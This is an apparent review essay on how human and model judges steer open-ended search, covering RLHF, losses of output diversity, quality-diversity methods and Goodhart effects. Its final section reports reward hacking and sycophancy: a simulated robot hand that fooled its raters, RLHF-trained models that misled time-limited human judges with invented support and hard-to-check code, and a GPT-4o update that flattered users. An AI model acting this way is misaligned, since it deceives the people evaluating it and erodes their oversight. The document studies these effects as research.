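The right answer in tests of research taste is uncertain, and a model's agreement with a project's authors is weak evidence of taste. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on 80 pairs of possible next steps for machine-learning projects. In each pair, one step came from the project's authors and the other from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders and chose the authors' suggestion both times in 45 to 67.5 percent of cases,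 compared with 25 percent for guessing. In a small pilot, people who saw each pair in only one order chose the authors' suggestion 61 percent of the time. A rule that picked the option worded more like the project description would have matched the authors in 80 percent of pairs, more than any model.

In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently chose the direction the authors had not suggested. Pooling the models' choices would not remove a preference they share.

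*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models propose when they have no options to choose from. Six models searched research papers published up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in 2026. Because human papers rarely match one another closely either, the researchers expressed the results as a share of the overlap among the human papers. The proposals' overlap with the human papers was 26 percent of that level for cited literature and 18 percent for ideas. Taken together, the proposals covered many of the same tasks and general methods as the human papers, but they seldom arrived at the same concrete approaches or research plans.

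A proposal that matches no human paper could be a good idea that people missed. To check, eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. Their ratings of expected success, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged 71 for the human papers, 54 for proposals that matched a human paper, and 47 for proposals that didn't. The reviewers therefore judged the unmatched proposals to be mostly weaker. But they correctly guessed that a proposal came from a machine 86 percent of the time, which may have influenced their scores. Matching people is also a poor measure of quality on its own. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but its proposals got the lowest ratings.

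### What mathematicians single out

Asking people for ratings is slow, and their answers may not match how they act. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Silvère Gangloff instead uses choices that mathematicians had already made. The main source is Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Contributors to Mathlib mark some theorems as the main results of a file, put some on lists of important theorems, and describe some by name. Gangloff treats each of these as a sign of interest, assuming that the more interesting people find a theorem, the more likely they are to single it out. This isn't always true, since a theorem may be listed because it is easy to teach or named because its author was famous.

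Each theorem x gets a score that adds up its measurable features:

I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_K φ_K(x).

Here φ₁ might be the length of the proof and φ₂ the number of assumptions, each measured relative to other theorems in the same subfield. The weights w say how much each feature counts, and a statistical model estimates them from the theorems that people singled out. The other judge in the study was Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that saw the theorem's statement without its name and rated its significance from 0 to 9. The table gives the AUROC for each method:

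| Method | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results behind the theorem | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features known once the theorem is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

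No single feature did as well as the combination. Adding data on how often later proofs used a theorem made almost no difference, so most of what could be predicted could be predicted as soon as someone had proved the theorem. When the language model's input also included the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on listed ones, apparently because it had information about which results mathematicians regard as landmarks. Both this model and the larger Llama model that Gangloff used as a check were open models from 2024, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

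The features worked well because Lean records exactly what each proof depends on. In ordinary papers, where most of this information is missing, features of the statement alone barely beat chance (0.529) at predicting which results authors would present in the introduction. The language model scored 0.669. It did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones, so memorization alone doesn't explain its score.

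Gangloff also asked how much of this taste people share. The analysis gave all three groups (those who mark, list and name theorems) one common set of weights, w₀, and allowed each group c its own small deviation from it. The share of a group's taste that the common weights capture is

s = (AUROC with w₀ − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5).

For main results, the ratio is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 0.91, compared with 0.99 for lists and 0.98 for names. The common weights favor theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements and draw on a deep chain of results from several subfields. Giving algebra, probability and other subfields their own weights did not improve the predictions.

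Individual mathematicians had tastes of their own. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors, split each author's papers in half, and used each half to estimate how that author's choices differed from the common pattern. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the settings, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the author's field. These differences in taste were stable but small, and accounting for them raised the AUROC by only 0.008.

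One set of weights for everyone would make search much easier, but these people share a training and a culture. The weights also worked well on the list of 100 famous theorems in Metamath, a separate library, scoring 0.769 against 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath. They did worse than chance, at 0.416, on named theorems in Metamath that are not named after a person. Most of those are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which are important but don't have deep proofs.

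### Variants and new definitions

The predictions were much weaker for near-copies, which a search produces in large numbers when it works by altering what it already has. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems, for example by weakening a theorem or restricting it to a special case, and kept those that a program could prove. The test was to pick the original from a group, typically of six. Using the features gave the right answer 33 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for guessing. These results exclude one feature, how predictable each statement was from the text before it, because authors write that text to lead up to the original. The features had first seemed to do well mainly because this one was included.

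Even that small advantage came from learning how the language model wrote its variants. When Gangloff tested the features on pairs with a kind of variant they had not been trained on, they identified the original 55 percent of the time against weakened versions and 56 percent against generalizations, where guessing would give 50, but only 16 percent of the time against special cases. The Qwen judge picked the original from the full groups only 34 percent of the time, though this is better than chance.

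New definitions were also hard to judge. Features available when someone writes a definition predicted which definitions Mathlib lists as main ones, with an AUROC of 0.609. The language model scored 0.549, and data on later use scored 0.677. A definition is valuable for the theorems it makes possible, but those don't exist yet when a search has to decide whether to keep it. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by what they help to prove.

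### Whose interest should guide the search

Herrmann and Schmidhuber, who measure interest by expected compression, doubt that human taste is the right target. By their measure, the same artifact can be fascinating to one system and useless to another. Suppose a system has stored a long table of the numbers 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on without noticing the pattern. The formula n(n + 1)/2 would be very interesting to that system because it could replace the whole table with one line, even though mathematicians have known the formula for centuries.

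Herrmann and Schmidhuber also worry about fields with no record of human taste to learn from. The results on definitions support this worry, since models trained on past choices were poor at judging new concepts. The two researchers accept that models of human interest have worked in practice. Their own alternative is harder to use, because finding out how much a system learns from something may require training the system on it first.

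The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the search. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a system that improves itself without any human filtering, so to them human taste matters only if it helps the machine learn. Gangloff argues that a machine could list true statements forever and hardly any would be worth having, so an explorer meant to produce something of value must account for what people find interesting. If people are to set the direction, the model's purpose is to match their judgment, even when the machine would learn more from another path.

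A system can also combine both standards, as OMNI does with learning progress and a model of human interest. This deals with the objection that people and machines learn from different things, but a new field still has no record of human taste. People would have to judge what the search finds so that the model could learn from their judgments.

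## Human selection compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models on human choices. A preference model learns to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the preference model scores highly. Ecoffet and colleagues propose studying whether preference models could also guide open-ended evolution. RLHF and interactive evolution both start with a person picking the better option, but they use that choice very differently.

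### How RLHF works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games. They cite Picbreeder among earlier work on optimizing for human preferences. In their system, three processes run at the same time:

- The agent acts in its environment and learns by trial and error to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
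- A person compares pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
- A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices and supplies the predicted rewards.

The reward model uses the same formula as other single-score models of people's tastes, called the Bradley-Terry model. The gap between the rewards of outputs A and B sets the predicted probability that a person prefers A:

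P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted split is even. If A's reward is higher by 1, the prediction is that 73 percent of choices go to A, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much harder to score consistently.

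For a language model, people compare two responses to the same prompt. Training then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the new model gives. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty is there to limit over-optimization, and β sets its strength.

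Preference training is now usually one stage of several. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) describes the default for deployed language models as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample responses, followed by preference training. Many developers replace the original form of RLHF with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO has the same goal but trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. After DPO, Olmo 3, an openly documented family of language models, goes through reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. Some of the preferences in its DPO data came from another language model, not from people.

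### What happens to each choice

Unlike a pluralistic preference model, standard RLHF combines everyone's comparisons into one reward, so people who want different things push that reward in opposite directions. Picbreeder users with different tastes could instead branch from the same image and evolve it separately.

Picbreeder users could also change their minds with every new grid, whereas in RLHF a change of mind just adds comparisons that contradict the earlier ones. Christiano's team kept asking for new comparisons as the agent improved. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Developers of language models still often use a fixed set of comparisons because it is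 simpler.

RLHF ends with a single trained model, and training discards the outputs that people rejected. Picbreeder kept every published picture, so its collection grew more varied over time. A single language model can still write many kinds of text if people ask for them, but it has only some probability of producing an unpopular kind of response, and further training can reduce that probability.

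The amount of human effort is harder to compare. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Picbreeder users made about 21 selections per published picture, but each selection meant looking over 15 pictures, and most users started from someone else's work. RLHF has the advantage once the reward model is trained, because the model can score any number of further attempts. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's behavior. Simulated robots needed 700 comparisons to nearly match agents trained on the true reward, while Atari agents were trained with 5,500 and had more mixed results.

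### How a 60 percent majority becomes 98 percent

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer output A to output B. A reward model that fits this exactly has a reward gap of

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a known formula for the model that best satisfies the training objective. The probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). The odds of A against B are therefore

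(starting odds) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

If the starting odds are even and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98 percent of the time. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds of A against B | Share of responses that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| No penalty | – | 100% |

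Without a penalty, the model would always produce the output the majority preferred, even if that majority were only 51 percent. On a site with branching, both outputs would stay in the collection, and the people who liked B could keep breeding from it, however few they were.

This calculation assumes that A and B are the only options, that the reward model is exact, and that training reaches the best possible model. In practice, a network may be unable to represent the best model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then drives it toward a narrow set of outputs. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 may not mean the same in two projects that scale their rewards differently. Christiano and colleagues, for example, rescaled theirs to a standard spread.

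Uneven starting odds also change the result. If the starting model favors B by 9 to 1, A still ends up with 87 percent when β is 0.1, but only 14 percent when β is 1, even though most people prefer A. Xiao and colleagues point out that the trained model reproduces people's split only if β is 1 and the starting odds are even. In their experiments, the starting model often overwhelmingly favored one of two responses.

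Whether choosing A 98 percent of the time is too much depends on what A and B are. If A is the right answer to a factual question and 40 percent of people got it wrong, a model should give A nearly every time. If A and B are two styles of picture, the 40 percent of people who prefer B will rarely get it. The reward gap is 0.41 in both cases, so training treats them the same.

B never disappears entirely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the best model gives every option some probability if the starting model did. But at 98 percent for A, only about one in six batches of ten responses would contain B. A larger β would make B more common, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that although the penalty preserves diversity, it lowers accuracy in training and can limit how much an initially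 weak model improves.

Another solution is to change the objective. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability across responses, so that the ideal model would give A 60 percent of the time. At first the smaller of their two models produced gibberish, because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless and the term rewarded those too. They then applied the term only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. The mismatch between the trained models and the reward model's preferences fell by only 29 percent for one language model and 41 percent for the other.

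*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each output's reward by the output's current probability. This reduces the reward for common outputs, and the model learns to produce outputs in proportion to their original rewards.

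### How much variety models lose

The example shows how preference training could reduce variety, but real models go through other kinds of training as well. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each stage for two versions of Olmo 3. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the diversity of the base model, which had learned only to predict text:

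| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions lost about two-thirds of their diversity, but the preference stage (DPO) accounted for 23 points of the loss in the Instruct version and only 4 in the Think version. The training data seem to explain much of the difference. The Think version had already learned from the outputs of just two other models, which left DPO little variety to remove. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety by training on broader data. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, mostly with checkable rewards, kept 93 percent of their diversity.

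Some of the drop in variety was harmless because it came from losing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83 percent of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 percent remained on a set of programming problems.

The trade-off is clearer in stories. For each prompt, the base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the fully trained models. Yet a model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97 percent of the time. The Think version's wording became more varied even as its stories became more alike, so counting distinct phrases would not have revealed the loss of variety.

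Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity fell at every stage, from supervised fine-tuning to DPO to reinforcement learning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a test of truthfulness got only one kind of answer, even when researchers asked them repeatedly. *Character-Name Concentration* also describes another team's work tracing a stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one model's training data, which fits Karouzos's emphasis on data.

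*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that a loss of variety isn't inevitable. Supervised fine-tuning left some models' output more varied than the text they were trained to imitate, depending on the model and the data. But the paper also reports that when two responses are equally correct, people tend to favor the one that was already more likely under the base model. Even a perfect reward model would learn this preference, and collecting more comparisons would not remove it. Xiao's objective would not remove it either, since it reproduces whatever people prefer. An open-ended search guided by such a reward would be biased against unusual artifacts, which may be the stepping stones it needs.

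### Getting some of it back

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Verbalized sampling, in which the random choice happens outside the model, can work because a model may be able to describe a range of options that it rarely produces. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among equally likely options. More than 94 percent of their answers were the same option, although the models could state the correct probabilities.

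Springer and colleagues asked for several stories at once, with instructions to make them different. This increased variety, but not to the level of the base models. In ordinary use, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after training the larger models were less varied. Karouzos and colleagues found that making the Think models skip their reasoning didn't restore variety and made them less accurate.

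Springer's team got better results by changing the training. They labeled the documents in a model's original training data with short descriptions, such as the topic and the people involved. Fine-tuning then taught the model to write a good response for a given description without changing which descriptions it tended to choose. To answer a prompt, the model first generates a description and then writes a response to match. These models lost as little as a sixth of the diversity that ordinary fine-tuning removed. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85 percent of the diversity gap to its base model. The experiments tested only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the method would preserve diversity under preference training.

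Some researchers instead change how training measures a model's distance from its target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the usual measure lets a model concentrate on one kind of high-reward output without covering the others. The reverse measure penalizes a model for leaving out anything the target includes. This measure is hard to compute over all possible outputs, so *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates it within small groups of answers to reasoning problems, training the model to spread its probability among the good answers. *TMPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators.

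### Asking people what counts as different

All these remedies are meant to keep a single model's output from narrowing. Quality-diversity search keeps an archive, so it doesn't need one model to produce everything, but someone usually has to choose the archive's categories. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) learn these categories from people.

Their method shows a person three artifacts and asks which of the last two is more like the first. A model places each artifact at a point on a map, usually in two dimensions, and learns to put similar artifacts close together. If the person considers artifact 2 more like artifact 1 than artifact 3 is, the loss is

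max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3)),

where D is the distance on the map and m is a margin. With a margin of 0.5, distances of 2 to the similar artifact and 1.5 to the other give a loss of 1. Training moves the points until the similar artifact is closer by at least 0.5. The program then uses the map as the grid for MAP-Elites. Human judgment therefore decides what counts as different, while a separate score decides what counts as good.

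Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach as many positions as possible. A program that knew the true positions answered 1,000 questions in place of a person. The search scored 72.5 out of 100 for the quality and variety of everything it found when it learned its categories from these answers, and 74.8 when it used the true positions as categories. The best method without feedback scored 53.0. In a maze, the search scored 42.0 with 200 simulated answers, slightly above the 40.0 scored by the best method without feedback.

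As in Pong, it helped to keep updating the learned model. The program updated its map four times during the search because early artifacts are a poor guide to how later ones will differ. When it learned the map only once, from random artifacts, the robot arm's score fell from 72.5 to 54.5 with the same number of answers.

They also used the method to find varied pictures for 100 prompts, such as "an image of a bear in a national park". A model trained on about 20,000 human judgments of similarity supplied 10,000 more judgments, and another model scored how well each picture fit the prompt. People then compared the results with an equally large set of the best-fitting pictures from ordinary random generation. Raters found the new set more varied 66.7 percent of the time and the ordinary set 24.8 percent, and they preferred the new set by 58.4 to 31.9 percent, with the rest undecided. The ordinary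 set was fairly easy to beat because it wasn't selected for variety. Still, the results show that people often like the extra variety, which a search could provide without making them choose every picture.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) independently describes a similar method, which also learns from people how to tell behaviors apart and passes the result to MAP-Elites. In simulated control tasks, its categories matched human requirements much better than those learned without feedback.

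### Replacing the feedback with a language model

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), language models did all the judging. In one experiment, GPT-4 rewrote poems, rated their quality from 1 to 10, and sorted them into 25 categories, from happy haiku to reflective hymns. The overall score was the sum of the best rating in each category, with a maximum of 250. The search scored 130 after 200 rounds, while 200 poems written without guidance scored 76.

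Most of that advantage came from covering more categories. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly for poems in randomly chosen categories, it did about as well as the best version of the search. But rewriting let later poems keep some of their ancestors' imagery, which separate requests could not do.

Human ratings narrowed the gap further. Bradley's team had people rate short stories and opinion pieces from the search and from simpler methods, without telling them which method produced each text. On a combined measure of quality and variety, the search scored 0.772, and repeatedly giving the model the same handwritten examples scored 0.767. That simpler method's texts averaged higher in quality, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9 for the search. The raters were the researchers and selected colleagues, and they agreed with the model about a text's category 83 percent of the time.

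Human raters agreed less with the model about quality among the texts it rated highest. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found texts that scored well with the model without being better written. They also note that their system varied only what they told it to vary. When they asked for stories with either a heroic spy or a heroic politician, many of the results neglected how the two characters interacted. Ding's method avoids naming the categories in advance, but its small map can represent only a few kinds of difference at once.

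Later methods bring diversity into preference training itself. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which favors responses that are both good and rare when choosing training examples, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. Unlike quality-diversity search, these methods don't keep an archive, so they can make a rare response more likely but can't guarantee that the model will still produce it after the next round of training.

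## How search comes to exploit its human judges

A search can exploit its human judges even if nothing in it represents them or tries to fool them. People overrate some artifacts, and a program that keeps the highest-rated ones will keep some of these along with the good ones, because the ratings don't distinguish them. If the program then breeds from the artifacts it kept, their descendants can inherit whatever caused the overrating, much as livestock inherited harmful traits that breeders never chose.

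### Value plus bias

Suppose a judge's score for an artifact is

score = value + bias,

where value is what the artifact is really worth and bias is the judge's error. Suppose also that value and bias are unrelated, and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

A search generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the expected best of n draws from a standard bell curve:

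(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

For 1,000 candidates this comes to 3.24, so the winner's expected score is 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6. Value and bias contribute equally to the spread of scores, so they contribute equally to the winner's score, at about 2.3 each. This is the breeder's equation with a heritability of one half. A perfect judge would have picked a candidate with an expected value of 3.24.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Value | Bias |
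|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Half of the winner's apparent merit is error, no matter how large the search is. But a larger search still finds better artifacts, so on these assumptions a biased judge is not a reason to stop the search early.

### When huge errors are less rare

That conclusion depends on the bell curve, where extreme errors are very rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a mathematical post on the Alignment Forum, notes that fewer than 1 percent of the draws at least 4 standard deviations above average reach 5. A very high score is therefore most likely to come from a fairly high value combined with a fairly high bias. If bias has a heavier tail, meaning that huge errors are less rare, a very high score is most likely to come from one huge error and an ordinary value.

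*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for the average value of all candidates that score above some threshold. If bias has a sufficiently heavier tail than value, then as the threshold rises, this average eventually falls back to that of candidates picked at random. If the tail of bias is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average rises indefinitely with the threshold. Both results assume that value and bias are unrelated.

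For an example with numbers, keep value on its bell curve and let bias follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that its standard deviation is still 1. The table gives the expected value of a candidate with a given score:

| Score | Value if bias follows a bell curve | Value if bias has a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
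| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy tail, a score of 3 is a good sign, but a score of 10 probably means that the judge has made a mistake. The highest score is typically about 3 among a few dozen candidates, about 7 among 1,000, and about 67 among a million, of which only about 0.06 is value. Past a certain point, searching through more candidates increases the bias in the top score and reduces the value.

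Even then, the winner is no worse than a random candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing a measure is useless, and distinguish it from a strong form, where it does harm. Over-optimizing could do harm if value and bias compete, as when an answer has room for only flattery or a correction. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed value and error to depend on each other. This didn't change the nature of the effect when both had light tails, but they found a case with heavy-tailed error where over-optimization occurs.

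Light tails don't fully protect against this either. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* considers a judge who is exactly right about unusually good or bad candidates but makes large, bell-shaped errors about ordinary ones. Strong selection then picks overrated ordinary candidates, because these are more common than excellent ones with the same score. A reader of the post objects more generally that a judge's errors won't behave like random noise once a search produces things unlike any the judge has seen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same danger and adds that it may not be visible under weak selection.

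Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about those two models on the text they sampled, but it provides little evidence about people's errors. Rating a few hundred artifacts would be unlikely to reveal an error that occurs once in a million, though a large search might find it.

### Capturing attention

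Selection can produce images that stimulate a visual system more strongly than natural ones do, and the clearest demonstration used the responses of single brain cells in place of human judgments. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, recorded from neurons in macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to complex shapes such as faces. A neural network trained on photographs turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. Each experiment began with 40 random textures, each shown to the monkey for a tenth of a second. The program kept the ten that made the neuron fire most and created 30 new ones by mutation and recombination. This continued for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

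The neurons' response to the evolved pictures rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and in 24 of those the evolved image drew the stronger response. For one neuron, which responded most strongly to monkeys' faces and bodies in a set of 2,550 natural images, the program repeatedly evolved a brown shape topped by a pinkish patch with dark spots. The program had no concept of a monkey and no information about the neuron except its firing rate.

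Ponce's team first tested the method on an image classifier, scoring each image by how strongly it activated a single unit of the network. Most of the evolved images activated their unit more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs did. For a unit that detects honeycombs, one evolved image scored about 1.4 times as high as the best photograph. Evolved images for such units matched their categories, so the classifier wasn't completely wrong. But a search guided only by its scores would select these images over every photograph of a real honeycomb in the collection.

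This is strong evidence about neurons and classifiers but only indirect evidence about attention, because the monkeys just had to keep their eyes on a point and made no choices. A later study with the same kind of generator, *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, connects the evolved images with gaze, which is closer to attention. Engagement on social media is more direct evidence that selection can capture people's attention, though most feeds select from posts people have already written.

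### Winning approval

Public rankings of language models draw on millions of human choices that reflect both content and presentation. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model that produces the ranking. Length had the strongest association with winning, with a coefficient eight times that of the next feature. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

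Tone is also associated with votes. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Preferring a certain tone can therefore be reasonable, given what the user wanted.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes on 116 models in the French government's arena and reconstructed the text that voters could see when they voted. After controlling for the model that wrote the answer and for other features of style, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11.0 percent higher odds of winning, and the same increase in vocabulary variety with 16.8 percent higher odds.

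That advantage in vocabulary raises an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50 to about 54 percent. The effect on one vote is small, but a model that always had the advantage would gain about 27 points on the arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Adjusting the ranking for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

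These associations don't prove that voters were fooled, since a longer answer may be more complete and bold text can make an answer easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with outside tests of ability and found no sign that the adjustment made them a better measure of ability. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. An experiment can separate form from content more cleanly. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji planted flaws in machine-written answers and found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

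In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It had to withdraw the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

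OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update four days after the release started. This is good evidence that ordinary approval can make a widely used system worse, but OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures isolating the effect of the ratings.

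### Producing false beliefs

A judge who misperceives what happened may reward a failure as a success. In the robot experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged short video clips of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) recounts that the hand moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The agent had tried many positions and this one earned approval, though the agent knew nothing about cameras or people. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They reported this as an anecdote, without counting how often it happened.

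Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured such an effect with language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained models with RLHF, then had people judge the models' responses to 250 problems per task from before and after training, with higher pay for correct judgments. Thirty-five people had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had up to ten minutes to judge each program.

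The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. Because they had too few human judgments of programs, they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, imitating how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
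|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The trained models gave selective or invented support for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to check.

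The cause of these results is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model received only the start of each passage during training. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. Neither model could learn much about which answers were correct, so training could reward little other than how plausible an answer sounded.

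Their full account for ICLR Blogposts describes a corrected run with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and increases in reward no longer came with decreases in accuracy. When they withheld the text from both models again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as it had in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the human study, test the task-specific reward or rerun the programming experiment, in which about 30 percent of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

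So the original figures are poor evidence of what normal RLHF does, but they do show that people with limited time can be misled by answers selected to sound right. The flaw Chandna's team found may also be common in open-ended search, since the judge of a truly new artifact often lacks the information needed to assess it.

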